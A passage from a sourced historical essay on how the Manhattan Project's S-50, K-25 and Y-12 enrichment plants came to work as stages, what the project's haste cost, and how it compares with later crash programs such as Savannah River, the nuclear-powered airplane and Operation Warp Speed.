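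Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around two designs, a gun for uranium and implosion for plutonium. In an implosion bomb, explosives surrounding the plutonium squeeze it inward. Nobody knew whether they could do this evenly enough until the first full test on July 16, 1945. Until then, the uranium gun was the only design that scientists were confident would work, so the project depended heavily on Oak Ridge for enriched uranium.

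X-10 had started too late to influence the design of Hanford's reactors, but Los Alamos got this warning from X-10's samples about ten months before Hanford's first plutonium arrived.

### A method the project had already rejected

By July, Groves had approved another enrichment plant, which would use thermal diffusion. His advisers had rejected that method in early 1943. They liked Abelson's equipment because it was simple and had almost no moving parts. But according to the Department of Energy's *Thermal Diffusion*, they concluded that a plant making a kilogram of highly enriched uranium a day would take 18 months and $75 million to build, and would start up so slowly that full production would not begin until early 1946.

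Groves's memoir gives a much higher figure. In a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *The basic apparatus is a column* (2025), he puts the minimum cost of using thermal diffusion alone at about two billion dollars, as much as the whole Manhattan Project cost, because the process needed so much steam. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, but either was a good reason not to rely on thermal diffusion alone.

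The thermal-diffusion plant only had to do part of the enrichment. In 1943, Eger Murphree, a chemical engineer on the S-1 Executive Committee, suggested that such a plant might replace the lower stages of K-25, but the committee turned him down. Groves adopted the idea of using thermal diffusion for partial enrichment more than a year after Murphree suggested it.

Oppenheimer revived thermal diffusion in 1944, after hearing about the pilot plant that Abelson was building at the Philadelphia Navy Yard. In the Nuclear Museum's *The S-50 Plant*, Abelson recalls that William Parsons, a naval officer working on the bomb, went to Los Alamos, and that Groves and his advisers came to the Naval Research Laboratory soon afterward. Groves knew little about the Navy's progress because Roosevelt had ordered that the bomb be an Army program and that the Navy be kept out of it, according to *The Navy and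 Thermal Diffusion*, from the Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI).

Histories give different dates for Oppenheimer's proposal, probably because he wrote two letters. He asked Conant for the Navy's reports on March 4 and sent Groves a proposal on April 28. Both Energy Department accounts put the letter to Groves in late April.

Oppenheimer had realized that operators could run the Navy's columns side by side, instead of passing uranium from one column to the next. This would produce much more uranium, though only slightly enriched, which Y-12 could use as feed in place of natural uranium. He estimated that this would increase Y-12's output by "some 30 or 40 percent", many months before K-25 could help.

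Groves waited until May 31 to appoint a review committee. Its members, who included Murphree and Warren Lewis, went to Philadelphia the next day. They agreed with Oppenheimer's reasoning but thought his numbers were optimistic. Enlarging the Navy's plant would not supply enough feed for Y-12, so they recommended a full-sized plant. Groves approved it on June 24, eight weeks after Oppenheimer's letter.

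### When the ninety days began

Groves hired the H. K. Ferguson Company of Cleveland, which had a record of finishing on time. Histories disagree about the deadline he gave it. In the Nuclear Museum's account, the historian Ray Smith says the contractor told Groves the plant could not be built in 90 days, and Groves answered, "You have 80 days." Other accounts say he wanted the plant operating in 75 days, or that he gave the company four months.

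OSTI says Ferguson had ninety days from September 27. That cannot be right, because part of the plant was already running by then. September 27 may instead have been the deadline, which would put the start at June 29, within a week of Groves's approval.

Counted from the approval, the ninety days ended on September 22. Crews broke ground on July 9, and 75 days from then also ended on September 22, so the two deadlines may be the same one counted from different starting points. Either way, Groves wanted the plant running by late September. He more cautiously told the Military Policy Committee to expect it by January 1, 1945. His advisers had estimated six months.

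The groundbreaking date also helps explain the claim that S-50 took only 69 days to build. The first group of columns started on September 16, 69 days after the July 9 groundbreaking. (The K-25 History Center puts the groundbreaking on July 6, which would make it 72 days.) Only about a third of the plant was complete by then, although the National Park Service's *S-50 Liquid Thermal Diffusion Plant* gives 69 days for building all of it.

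### Twenty-one copies

The Navy's pilot plant was a single rack of 102 columns. On June 26, Groves and three others collected the blueprints in Philadelphia, and Ferguson's engineers planned 21 copies of the rack for a total of 2,142 columns.

The project had a design but still needed someone to make the columns, which had to be extremely precise. It approached 23 manufacturers, and only two accepted. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History counts 21 firms that declined, probably from the same group.

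S-50 also needed an enormous amount of steam. Ferguson put the plant beside the K-25 power station, which was nearly finished and had spare capacity because K-25 had no barriers. The barrier delay therefore helped make S-50 possible. Without the delay, Ferguson would also have had to build a large boiler plant, which could easily have taken longer than the columns.

Operators trained on the Navy's rack in Philadelphia while crews built the copies. On September 2, a cylinder of uranium compound exploded there and broke nearby steam pipes. Two men died and 11 were injured. Investigators blamed the cylinder, which was nickel-lined steel. The Navy had used it instead of solid nickel because the Army had taken over nickel production. Groves stopped the training in Philadelphia, and Abelson and 15 of his staff moved to Oak Ridge to continue it.

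When crews at Oak Ridge tried to start the first rack, they heard a loud noise and saw a cloud of escaping steam. The plant manager would normally have shut the rack down, but he was under so much pressure to get the plant operating that he carried on. Tests that fall found many leaking pipes that needed more welding.

The output figures in this table come from the Department of Energy.

| Month | State of the plant | Product |
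|---|---|---|
| September 1944 | First of 21 racks starts on September 16 | None reported |
| October 1944 | Leaks and repairs | 10.5 pounds |
| November 1944 | Leaks and repairs | 171.8 pounds |
| December 1944 | Six racks running by the end of the month | 20 pounds |
| January 1945 | All 21 racks installed | Not given |
| February 1945 | More racks starting | 3,158 pounds |
| March 1945 | All 21 racks running | Not given |
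| June 1945 | Full operation | 12,730 pounds |

Ferguson had one rack running by the late-September deadline, and six by the date Groves had given the committee. From October through December, the plant made about 202 pounds of product, as much as it made in half a day the following June. The early start gave the operators practice and exposed the leaks, but the plant supplied almost nothing to Y-12 in those months.

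Replication still saved much construction time. The Navy took from January to July 1944 to build one rack. Ferguson had its first copy running in 69 days and installed all 21 in roughly the time the Navy had needed for one. This comparison somewhat overstates the time saved by replication, because Ferguson had the Manhattan Project's priority ratings and the Navy did not.

Commissioning was slower, and it took another six months after the first rack started to get all of them running. The design had no fault as serious as the dirty oil system at Y-12, but the crews had to make thousands of welds in a hurry, then find and fix the leaks in each of the 21 racks.

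### How the rivals became stages

Groves originally planned to send S-50's product to Y-12 until K-25 was working. The three plants did not operate in a fixed sequence until the spring of 1945.

In March 1945, by Gosling's account, Y-12's Beta racetracks were finishing material from the Alpha racetracks along with small amounts from K-25 and S-50. In April, K-25's product reached 1.1 percent uranium-235, while S-50's was only about 0.85 percent. It no longer made sense to send S-50's material straight to Y-12, so from late April all of it went to K-25.

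This order suited each plant. S-50 could enrich a lot of uranium slightly, but was far too slow at enriching it further. K-25 could also handle large quantities and, once it had barriers, could enrich the uranium much further than S-50 could. The racetracks could reach the level needed for a bomb, but each could process only a little uranium at a time, so the project gained most by feeding them uranium that was already enriched.

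Suppose, for simplicity, that a racetrack processes the same number of uranium atoms every day and collects a fixed fraction of the uranium-235 among them. Its output of uranium-235 then rises in proportion to the share of uranium-235 in its feed.

| Feed | Uranium-235 in every 10,000 atoms | Output compared with natural feed |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 71 | 1 |
| S-50 product | 85 | 1.2 times |
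| K-25 product, April 1945 | 110 | 1.5 times |
| K-25 product, June 1945 | 700 | About 10 times |

The real gains were different because the example ignores losses, assumes there was always enough of the richer feed, and treats Y-12 as a single stage, although it had two. But the example agrees well with Oppenheimer's estimate. He had expected feed with about 1 percent uranium-235, or 100 atoms in every 10,000, which would have raised output by about 40 percent. S-50's actual product would have raised it by about 20 percent.

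It also shows how much better it was to improve the feed than to build more racetracks. To get a 20 percent increase by building, the project would have had to add nearly two Alpha racetracks to the nine already built or planned, and find magnet coils, electrical parts and operators for them.

The uranium in the Hiroshima bomb was enriched through an arrangement of plants that kept changing. Y-12's main feed was natural uranium at first, and K-25's product became more important in the last few months. Histories often give figures for the finished chain, in which S-50 raised the uranium-235 content from 0.7 to 0.9 percent, K-25 raised it to 23 percent, and Y-12 raised it to 89 percent. But K-25 did not reach 23 percent until September 1945, after the war had ended.

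The two plants still competed for steam, because S-50 could use the entire output of the K-25 power station and K-25 needed more of it as its own stages started. In February 1945 the project approved a separate boiler plant for S-50, using surplus boilers that the Navy had bought for small warships. The first boiler started in July, and crews finished the boiler plant on August 15, the day Japan announced its surrender.

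The project's leaders could build this chain because they had kept both uranium plants going through the crisis and were willing to add a third. Lenfle contrasts this choice with the usual advice to pick the best method and drop the others. It also helped that Kellex had designed K-25 to run in sections.

### What each plant contributed to the bombs

The uranium for the bomb dropped on Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, came from Oak Ridge, where Y-12 did the final enrichment. The plutonium for the July test and for the bomb dropped on Nagasaki on August 9 came from Hanford. *The atomic bomb* (2026) calls both gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation critical to securing enough enriched uranium, but we cannot tell from that how much later the bomb would have been ready without one of them.

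The Department of Energy estimates that S-50 sped up the delivery of bomb-grade uranium to Los Alamos by about a week. That is plausible. If better feed increased Y-12's output by 20 percent, Y-12 would have gained a week after five weeks of using it. S-50 made large amounts for only about two months before its product started going to K-25.

The effects of dropping the other plants are conjecture. The last column of this table is mostly inference from the dates and enrichment levels.

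| Plant | Documented contribution | Likely result of dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| S-50 | Slightly enriched feed for Y-12, then for K-25 | Hiroshima bomb's uranium about a week later (official estimate) |
| K-25 | Increasingly rich feed for Y-12 in 1945 | Uranium bomb later, probably by weeks or months |
| Y-12 | Final enrichment for the Hiroshima bomb | No uranium bomb by August 1945 |
| X-10 | Plutonium samples that ruled out the gun | Later start on implosion, perhaps by many months |
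| Hanford | Plutonium for the test and the Nagasaki bomb | No plutonium bomb by August 1945 |

The conclusion about Y-12 is the safest of these. When the war ended, K-25's product was still far less enriched than the uranium used in the bomb. If the leaders had dropped the electromagnetic method in 1942, they would probably have kept the original plan for K-25 to enrich uranium to 90 percent. The plant would still have had to wait for the barrier and would also have needed the difficult upper stages.

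K-25's contribution is harder to judge. Y-12 could eventually have made enough uranium for a bomb from natural feed, perhaps a little sooner if it had been given the workers and equipment that went to K-25. But K-25's product improved so quickly in the last months that doing without it would probably have delayed the bomb by much more than the week S-50 is credited with saving.

Groves wrote afterward that if he had understood what thermal diffusion could do, he would have built a "much bigger and better" plant much sooner, with an appreciable effect on uranium production in June and July 1945. He was probably partly right. Acting on Oppenheimer's letter at once could have saved most of the eight weeks before the approval, and workers could have started fixing S-50's leaks that much earlier. But he could not have started the plant a year earlier without another source of steam, because contractors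 only began building the K-25 power station in June 1943.

Hanford supplied the plutonium for the July 1945 test without help from the three uranium plants, so abandoning those plants would not have delayed the first nuclear explosion, and might have brought it forward by releasing workers for Hanford. The United States would have had fewer bombs in August. But choosing plutonium alone in July 1944 would have meant relying entirely on implosion, which had not worked yet. By the time the test showed that implosion worked, a year later, Oak Ridge had already made most of the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb.

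## 1945 to today: what the speed cost

On September 9, 1945, less than five weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Groves shut down S-50, which had run for less than a year. That month he also put Y-12's Alpha racetracks on standby, because K-25 could now feed the Beta racetracks directly. Hanford's three reactors kept running, according to Gosling, but the Army closed one of the site's two separation areas.

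The project had spent nearly $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, some of it on plants that were useful for only a few months. The share spent to save time is harder to estimate, because even a slow program would have needed very large factories.

### Where the money went

The totals below come from Brookings, a research institute. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) gives the split between plant and operations. Both sources used an official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that replaced the Manhattan District in 1947. Amounts are in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

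| Site or purpose | Total to end of 1945 | Share | Plant | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-25 | 512 | 27% | 458 | 54 |
| Y-12 | 478 | 25% | 301 | 177 |
| S-50 | 16 | 1% | 11 | 5 |
| X-10 and its laboratories | 27 | 1% | 12 | 15 |
| Oak Ridge headquarters and central utilities | 156 | 8% | 101 | 55 |
| Hanford | 390 | 21% | 340 | 50 |
| Uranium, graphite and other special materials | 103 | 5% | 21 | 83 |
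| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% | 37 | 37 |
| Research and development | 70 | 4% | 63 | 6 |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% | 23 | 15 |
| Heavy-water plants | 27 | 1% | 16 | 11 |
| **Total** | **1,890** | **100%** | **1,382** | **508** |

The official history does not define "plant" or "operations". Wellerstein guesses that "plant" means construction and large one-time purchases, and "operations" means daily costs such as wages and electricity.

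If he is right, Y-12 cost about a third less to build than K-25 but more than three times as much to run. Y-12 started more than a year earlier and needed a huge operating staff. Los Alamos, the most famous part of the project, accounted for only 4 percent of the spending.

Some histories give a total of about $2.2 billion. Gosling says that Groves had spent that much by the end of the war, but the figure probably includes more than a year of peacetime spending, because Statista puts spending through the end of 1946 at $2.19 billion.

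### How far off the estimates were

When the Army offered Groves the job in September 1942, he understood that the whole project would cost less than $100 million. In a memoir passage quoted in Isegoria's *It was much less than our total over-all spending* (2025), he recalls that this was more than the cost of almost any single Army construction job but less than the Army's construction program spent in a normal week.

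In December 1942 Roosevelt approved a program that Gosling puts at $500 million. By the end of 1945 the project had spent nearly four times that amount.

Bush had also estimated the cost of each plant. He expected K-25 to cost $150 million, but its builders spent about three times that on a plant with far fewer stages than he had planned. Hanford cost $340 million to build, compared with his estimate of $100 million. Y-12 cost 30 times his estimate of $10 million, though that estimate was for a much smaller plant.

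Haste explains only part of this. Groves doubled Y-12 because Los Alamos had tripled its estimate of the material in a bomb, and a slower builder would have had to respond to that too. But Bush also had to estimate the cost without finished designs. If the engineers had completed their research first, he could have given Roosevelt a much better estimate, even if the plants had cost just as much.

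Spending reached $100 million a month by mid-1944, according to Gosling. At that rate the $500 million would have lasted five months. In its peak year the project took about 0.4 percent of national output. Through August 1945, by Brookings' count, the project cost a little less than the military spent on small arms and about a third of what the military spent on tanks.

Brookings converts the project's cost to about $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars, and Wellerstein converts it to about $30 billion in 2012 dollars. Much of the gap is inflation between those years, but the choice of index also matters. A price index measures what the same goods would cost now, while a wage index measures what it would cost to hire the same workers. Wellerstein used a wage index because most of the work was construction.

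A third method, comparing shares of the economy, gives a much larger number. The project's share in its peak year was 0.4 percent, which would be $84 billion for that year alone in an economy of $21 trillion, about the size of the American one in 2020. The choice of method can make the project look small or large next to today's spending on AI infrastructure.

### How much of the cost came from haste

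A project in a hurry can waste money in at least four ways, and the surviving accounts cover them very unevenly.

| Extra cost | Examples | Known amount |
|---|---|---|
| Routes dropped or never needed | Centrifuge, heavy-water plants | $27 million for heavy water; no separate figure for the centrifuge |
| Plants soon closed | S-50, Y-12's Alpha racetracks | $16 million for S-50; part of the $301 million spent on building Y-12 |
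| Rework after skipping pilot plants | Y-12's magnet coils and Beta equipment | Months of delay, but no dollar figure |
| Premium prices for time | Overtime, constant rehiring, rushed orders | Almost nothing |

The heavy-water plants are the clearest case of paying for something the project never needed. DuPont and a Canadian company built them in West Virginia, Alabama, Indiana and British Columbia in case graphite worked badly in Hanford's reactors. Graphite worked, and nobody used the heavy water on a large scale during the war. But the precaution was fairly cheap, since the project spent more than 14 times as much on Hanford.

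S-50 also seems to have been worth its cost. By the official estimate, it brought forward delivery of bomb-grade uranium by about a week. It cost less than $16 million, while the whole project was spending about $23 million a week in mid-1944.

Brookings puts World War II's total cost to the United States at about $3.3 trillion in 1996 dollars, an average of about $17 billion per week of fighting. The Manhattan Project had cost $20 billion, in the same dollars, through August 1945, so ending the war two weeks sooner could have been worth more than the entire project in money alone. The comparison is rough, because military spending did not stop on the day Japan surrendered, and historians still disagree about how much the bombs hastened the surrender.

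Y-12's Alpha racetracks are the largest identifiable cost of haste. The first working one ran for about 20 months before Groves put it on standby, and the ones in the extension ran for 14 months at most. A builder with more time might have waited for K-25 and never built them. But they did much of the enrichment for the Hiroshima bomb, so the spending achieved its purpose of getting a bomb in 1945 instead of later.

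The accounts do not list the cost of the Alpha racetracks separately from that of the Beta racetracks, which stayed in use. Construction of all of Y-12, S-50 and the heavy-water plants came to $327 million, just under a quarter of the project's spending on plant. Because that total includes Beta, the true share for the plants that closed must be lower, but the total also leaves out the separation area that the Army closed at Hanford.

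Rework is much harder to price. Brookings notes that nobody seems to know what each facility spent in each year, so we can't look up what Y-12 cost while Alpha 1 was out of service, let alone how much of that went on rewinding coils.

The premium paid for time is even harder to estimate, and company profits were not the main part of it. DuPont took a fee of one dollar above its costs. According to Gosling, people had accused the company of profiteering in the First World War, and it was anxious to avoid the same accusation again. It also offered its patents to the government and promised to leave the bomb business after the war.

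The project paid for long work weeks and for replacing workers who quit. It also delayed other factories' orders, and its accounts would not include the expense of those delays. To measure the full extra cost of speed, someone would have had to build the same plants slowly for comparison.

### Land, housing and injuries

About 3,000 people left their homes at Oak Ridge within weeks, according to a photo caption in Gosling's history, though Gosling describes the land as marginal farmland with "relatively few families". One of those who left later asked who could have refused when the government needed the land to win the war.

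At Hanford the Army took nearly half a million acres and cleared the farming towns of Hanford and White Bluffs. The Wanapum, a Native people who wintered and fished along that stretch of the Columbia River, lost access to it, and the Yakama and other tribes lost hunting and fishing grounds.

A slower project would probably also have taken people's land, because the plants needed isolation and a lot of water or electricity. But it could have given residents more notice and settled on a price before they left, which the Army often failed to do at Oak Ridge.

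The workers who replaced them lived in crowded conditions. In early 1943 planners designed Oak Ridge for about 13,000 residents, but by September 1945 it had 75,000. Gosling counts 10,000 family homes, 13,000 dormitory places, 5,000 trailers and more than 16,000 places in barracks and hutments (small, crude huts). The Army also segregated the town. Black workers mostly lived in hutments in a separate area, and even the teenagers' dances were segregated. Haste explains the crowding, but the Army could have built just as fast without segregating anyone.

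The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History counts 62 deaths at Hanford and Oak Ridge from January 1943 through June 1945, 54 of them among construction employees. Another 3,879 workers suffered disabling injuries. About half of the project's workers were in construction. Wellerstein (2015) points out in *How to die at Los Alamos* that most of the accidents were ordinary ones involving heavy machinery, ditches and collapsing buildings.

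The wartime construction period was still more dangerous than what followed. *Operational accidents and radiation exposure experience*, a review of the American atomic program from 1943 to 1975, reports 321 deaths, including 184 in construction. If the wartime count is comparable with this one, nearly 30 percent of the construction deaths in those 32 years happened in the first two and a half, though the program also employed far more construction workers then than later.

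The Manhattan District considered its safety record outstanding. Over about 848 million hours of work, it reported injury rates 62 percent below those of comparable private industry, and it estimated that its safety program had saved 94 lives. The program cost about $2.8 million, or a dollar a month per employee. These figures are some evidence that contractors can build quickly without an unusual number of accidents if they also spend money on safety.

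That record warrants caution because the District was judging its own work. Its figures leave out Los Alamos, where the museum counts 24 deaths, including two from accidental nuclear chain reactions. A count limited to Hanford and Oak Ridge also omits the two men who died in the explosion at the Navy's thermal-diffusion plant in Philadelphia. Injury reports from 1945 could not include cancers or other illnesses that appeared decades later.

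### Hanford's waste

Extracting plutonium leaves large amounts of radioactive and chemically hazardous liquid. Hanford's wartime builders put it in underground tanks and left its permanent disposal for later. The site now has about 55 million gallons of waste in 177 tanks, according to *Hanford Cleanup*, a May 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office. Some of the tanks are probably leaking.

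In 2025 the Department of Energy estimated that finishing the cleanup of the whole Hanford site would cost between $364 billion and $589 billion, with active work continuing until 2086. The government has already spent $65 billion, according to Exchange Monitor. Radwaste Solutions' *Cost to finish cleaning up Hanford site could exceed $589 billion* (2025) gives the 2022 estimate as $300 billion to $641 billion. The new range is narrower but still spans $225 billion.

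Wartime haste accounts for at most part of this cost, because Hanford produced plutonium for more than 40 years and only about 11 months of production came before Japan surrendered. If every month of production had left the same amount of cleanup work, the wartime share would be about 2 percent, or between $7 billion and $12 billion. Even that is more than it cost to build and run Hanford through 1945, which Wellerstein puts at $6.2 billion in 2012 dollars.

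This estimate is crude because output and methods changed a great deal over 40 years, and the cleanup figures include spending many decades from now. The wartime builders may also deserve blame for more than their own waste, since they started the practice of storing it in tanks. But their successors had four decades of peacetime to change that practice, without the excuse of racing Germany.

Decisions made now could affect the cost of cleanup more than anything done in 1944. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) estimates that mixing much of the less radioactive waste into a material like concrete, rather than turning it into glass, could save up to $210 billion.

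### Was there a race?

The leaders accepted most of these costs because they thought Germany might build a bomb first. Some critics argue this was a mistake. In June 1942, six months before Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants, Germany decided against a large bomb program. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the German physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany also needed its scarce materials and workers for other weapons.

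On this view, the scientists who urged Roosevelt to act mainly brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner, perhaps by a decade. The United States would have found it hard to justify spending so much in peacetime, and the Soviet Union caught up in four years with the help of spies inside the American project. The critics suggest that countries might have had a better chance of agreeing to control the bomb if it had come after Joseph Stalin's death in 1953. People worried about a race to build advanced AI draw a more general lesson from the case, that a country should make sure it has a rival before it starts racing.

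The usual reply is that Roosevelt and his advisers could not have known the state of the German program. Gosling notes that the United States had little reliable intelligence about it until late in the war. In 1944 Alsos, an American intelligence mission that followed the Allied armies into Europe, found that the German effort had foundered by mid-1942 and had never got beyond laboratory work.

This reply is convincing for the decisions of 1942. German scientists had discovered fission, and even a modest chance of a German monopoly on the bomb justified a large expense. But the reply defends only the leaders' judgment, and the critics could still be right that the world would have been better off if the project had gone more slowly.

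Their estimate of a decade is conjecture, though. Soviet scientists were also working on a bomb by the end of the war, so an American delay might have let the Soviet Union build one first.

The reply is weaker for 1944. By then the Americans knew that a bomb required enormous factories. Wellerstein argues that Germany's failure to attempt anything on that scale matters more than what its physicists misunderstood. Groves and his advisers might have guessed that Germany could not build such plants while the Allies were bombing it, but they could not rule out a cheaper method they had missed.

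Better intelligence on Germany's bomb program would have been extremely valuable to a project spending $100 million a month, but it was hard to get. The Alsos mission, sent to gather it, depended on the armies reaching the places where German scientists worked. By the time the mission had established how far the Germans had got, the project's employment and spending had already peaked, and slowing down would have saved much less than a year earlier.

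After Germany surrendered in May 1945, the work continued at full speed because the United States was still fighting Japan. In July, 70 scientists signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard, one of the first people to press for an American program. The signers reminded President Harry Truman that they had begun the work as a defense against Germany, and asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused a chance to surrender.

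## 1946 to 2021: later crash programs and how they compare

People who propose a crash program often cite the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, which put Americans on the Moon. People remember both in large part because they worked. To learn how often crash programs work, we would also need to know about the ones that failed.

### The selection problem

Suppose governments had started 20 crash programs and five had succeeded. If historians wrote about four of the successes but only three of the failures, a reader would know of seven programs and conclude that more than half had worked, when the true rate was one in four. Nobody has a complete list of real crash programs, so we can't correct for this bias by counting all the successes and failures.

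One success is also weak evidence of what the odds were beforehand. DuPont's managers may have been right to doubt that they could mass-produce plutonium by 1945, and the project may have been lucky.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) compares the first two with a less successful case, the federal energy research that followed the oil crises of the 1970s. Lack of money doesn't fully explain the energy programs' weaker results. In 2008 dollars, the Manhattan Project spent an average of $4 billion a year, Apollo $7 billion, and the energy programs $7 billion from 1975 to 1980. At their peak, however, the energy programs took 0.1 percent of national output, compared with 0.4 percent for each of the other two.

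The study also points to differences in purpose. The government wanted a bomb and a Moon landing, and it was its own customer for both. It wanted several things from energy research that sometimes conflicted, including cleaner energy and a wider choice of fuels, and private buyers had to find the results worth paying for. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a federal body meant to support large projects that industry considered too uncertain, closed in 1986, partly because energy prices had fallen. Even a synthetic-fuel plant that worked as designed could lose its customers when oil became cheap.

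Three cases are still very few, and two of them were in the study because policymakers already admired them.

### Building with knowledge of an earlier plant

Later builders of plutonium plants knew that the process worked. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a plutonium device, on August 29, 1949, years earlier than President Truman and most American experts had expected. Klaus Fuchs, who had worked on the American plutonium bomb as part of the British team, had spied for the Soviets.

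Even so, the Soviet test came four years after Nagasaki, while the Americans had taken about 31 months from Roosevelt's approval to their own first test. The Soviets knew what to build but still needed uranium. *Savannah River Site Cold War*, a history of a later American plant, says the Soviet program desperately needed the rich Czechoslovak mines and gained direct access to them after the communist coup of February 1948. The Soviet Union was also rebuilding after a devastating invasion, so the comparison doesn't show that American methods were better.

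The Soviet test prompted the United States to expand its own production. In July 1950, Truman asked Congress for two new reactors, and DuPont agreed to design, build and run them, again for a fee of one dollar, though this time per year. DuPont's president was now Crawford Greenewalt, who had chosen water cooling for Hanford. The plan for the Savannah River Plant in South Carolina soon grew to five reactors.

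The first Savannah River reactor started up in December 1953, three years after engineers sketched the concept. Another reactor, C, took 38 months from the start of construction to operation, almost three times as long as Hanford's B reactor. *Savannah River Site Cold War* calls this "quite slow" by Hanford standards, though later nuclear engineers found the pace of the whole project remarkable.

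DuPont had more experience than in 1943, but the new reactors used heavy water instead of the graphite used at Hanford. This was partly because the government wanted to be able to switch between making plutonium and tritium, a form of hydrogen used in hydrogen bombs. DuPont therefore also built a heavy-water plant with 144 process towers. It postponed some design decisions until research had settled them, and it built two pilot plants, one to test for corrosion and one to try out chemical separation. The builders of Hanford's second and third reactors, by contrast, had been able to repeat the first.

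The slower pace may have been a reasonable choice, since the country already had working reactors at Hanford. The government was also building in many places at once. According to *An Atomic History*, expansions approved in 1952 raised its investment in atomic plants to $7.5 billion, five times the 1947 level. It no longer had to invest in several unproven enrichment methods. Its new plant in Ohio used gaseous diffusion, which K-25 had already shown to work.

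### An airplane that never flew

In May 1946 the Air Force began paying for studies of a nuclear-powered airplane, which could stay in the air much longer than one burning ordinary fuel. In 1948 a group of scientists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that achieving nuclear flight would probably take about 15 years and cost well over $1 billion.

The government canceled the program in March 1961, after 15 years and $1.04 billion. GAO, which reviewed it in 1963, found that engineers had run jet engines on the ground with heat from a reactor. But no airplane had flown on nuclear power, and nobody had built a prototype.

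The program pursued two engine designs in parallel. General Electric worked on a direct design, in which air passed through the reactor and out of the exhaust. Pratt & Whitney worked on an indirect one, in which liquid metal carried the reactor's heat to the engine. Having two designs protected the Air Force if one failed, but neither would be of much use if it stopped needing the airplane. Ballistic missiles and ordinary aircraft were improving quickly, so military interest in the project kept rising and falling.

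It also shifted between being a research program and a rushed attempt to develop a weapon. The Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for the reactor, once waited more than two years for the Defense Department to make a major decision. Important reactor experiments started about 18 months late, possibly because the commission and General Electric could not agree on an indemnity clause in their contract. In 1942, Bush had asked Roosevelt to authorize cover for contractors' losses before construction began.

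The auditors identified about $17 million of buildings that had little or no use and $3 million of unused design work, together about 2 percent of the cost. Most of the money went to work that people used at the time, but the airplane it was for was never built. The commission argued that the research on heat-resistant materials and radiation shielding had helped the space program, but said nobody could calculate by how much.

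This is an imperfect test of the crash method. The program spent an average of about $69 million a year, an amount the Manhattan Project spent in three weeks in mid-1944. With steady goals and much more money, it might have produced an airplane. But the goals may have kept changing because the engineers were not delivering. Even so, the case shows that an expensive program with two technical routes and experienced contractors can produce nothing its customer can use.

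### Operation Warp Speed

The closest recent parallel to building Oak Ridge and Hanford is Operation Warp Speed, the American program to develop and manufacture COVID-19 vaccines. The government announced it on May 15, 2020, as a partnership between the Defense Department and the Department of Health and Human Services. Its goal was 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021.

According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), officials spread the risk by choosing six vaccine candidates, two of each of three types. The mRNA vaccines give the body's cells genetic instructions for making a protein found on the virus. Viral-vector vaccines deliver similar instructions inside a different, altered virus. Protein vaccines contain the protein itself. Only the protein type had been used before in a licensed vaccine.

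The first orders, for 100 million doses from each company, appear in GAO's *COVID-19* (2021).

| Company | Vaccine type | Value of first order | Payment before authorization? | Status on March 27, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | mRNA | $1.95 billion | No | Authorized December 11, 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | $1.2 billion | Yes | Authorized December 18, 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Viral vector | $1 billion | Yes | Authorized February 27, 2021 |
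| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | $1.2 billion | Yes | In final trials |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion | Yes | In final trials |
| Sanofi | Protein | $1.8 billion | Yes | In mid-stage trials |

Protein vaccines had the best record but turned out to be the slowest type. If officials had backed only them, the program would have had no authorized vaccine in March 2021. Conant had worried in 1942 about unknowingly backing the slower method, and here the slower method would have been the obvious choice.

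Hedging across six vaccines was expensive. The three companies without an authorized vaccine accounted for $4.6 billion of the $8.75 billion in first orders, although the government could cancel those orders and might not pay the full amount. The hedge was also incomplete, because all six vaccines trained the immune system to recognize the same protein and could all have failed if that protein had been the wrong target.

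The program also relied on concurrency. A vaccine company normally finishes one stage of testing before it pays for the next, and waits for good results before manufacturing on a large scale. Under Warp Speed, companies combined or overlapped some trials and started large-scale manufacturing while the trials were still running. They would throw away the doses of any vaccine that failed.

Doing this work in parallel mainly put money at risk. Every company still collected early safety data from a small group before starting large trials, and regulators waited for the results of those trials before authorizing a vaccine. The first two vaccines showed about 95 percent efficacy. GAO concluded that development had generally followed traditional practices on a shorter schedule.

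The contracts divided the financial risk differently for each company. Moderna received payments as it reached agreed milestones, even without an authorization. The government also offered it an extra $3 a dose if regulators authorized the vaccine by January 31, 2021. Moderna beat that deadline by six weeks and so qualified for $300 million on the first 100 million doses. Pfizer took no federal money for development and would be paid only for doses it delivered after authorization. Its vaccine was authorized first, so the program was not the only reason for the speed, though a guaranteed order for $1.95 billion probably helped.

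The first authorization came less than seven months after the program's announcement, and health workers gave the first shots on December 14. But much of the science predated the program. The Defense Department had awarded Moderna a grant in 2013 of up to $24.6 million for mRNA research, and Johnson & Johnson had already used its vector for an Ebola vaccine.

### From authorization to supply

As at Y-12, the first output came long before an adequate supply.

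| Date | Federal spending commitments | Doses released for distribution |
|---|---|---|
| End of December 2020 | About $13 billion | Not given |
| January 31, 2021 | Not given | 63.7 million |
| March 2021 | At least $20 billion (March 14) | 226 million (March 29) |

Manufacturers released an average of 8 million doses a week until mid-February and 24 million a week from late February through March. At the higher rate, they would have reached 300 million in about three more weeks. By April 1 the government had ordered 1.2 billion doses.

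Companies ran into shortages like those of the 1940s. One factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that had usually shipped within a week before the pandemic. The government gave all six vaccines priority ratings, this time under the Defense Production Act. Most of the companies found the ratings useful. Johnson & Johnson warned that giving them to several vaccine makers could cause shortages of other medicines and encourage hoarding. Federal officials acknowledged that the ratings were starting to crowd out other producers, including makers of flu vaccine. Health officials replied that the main cause of the shortages was worldwide demand.

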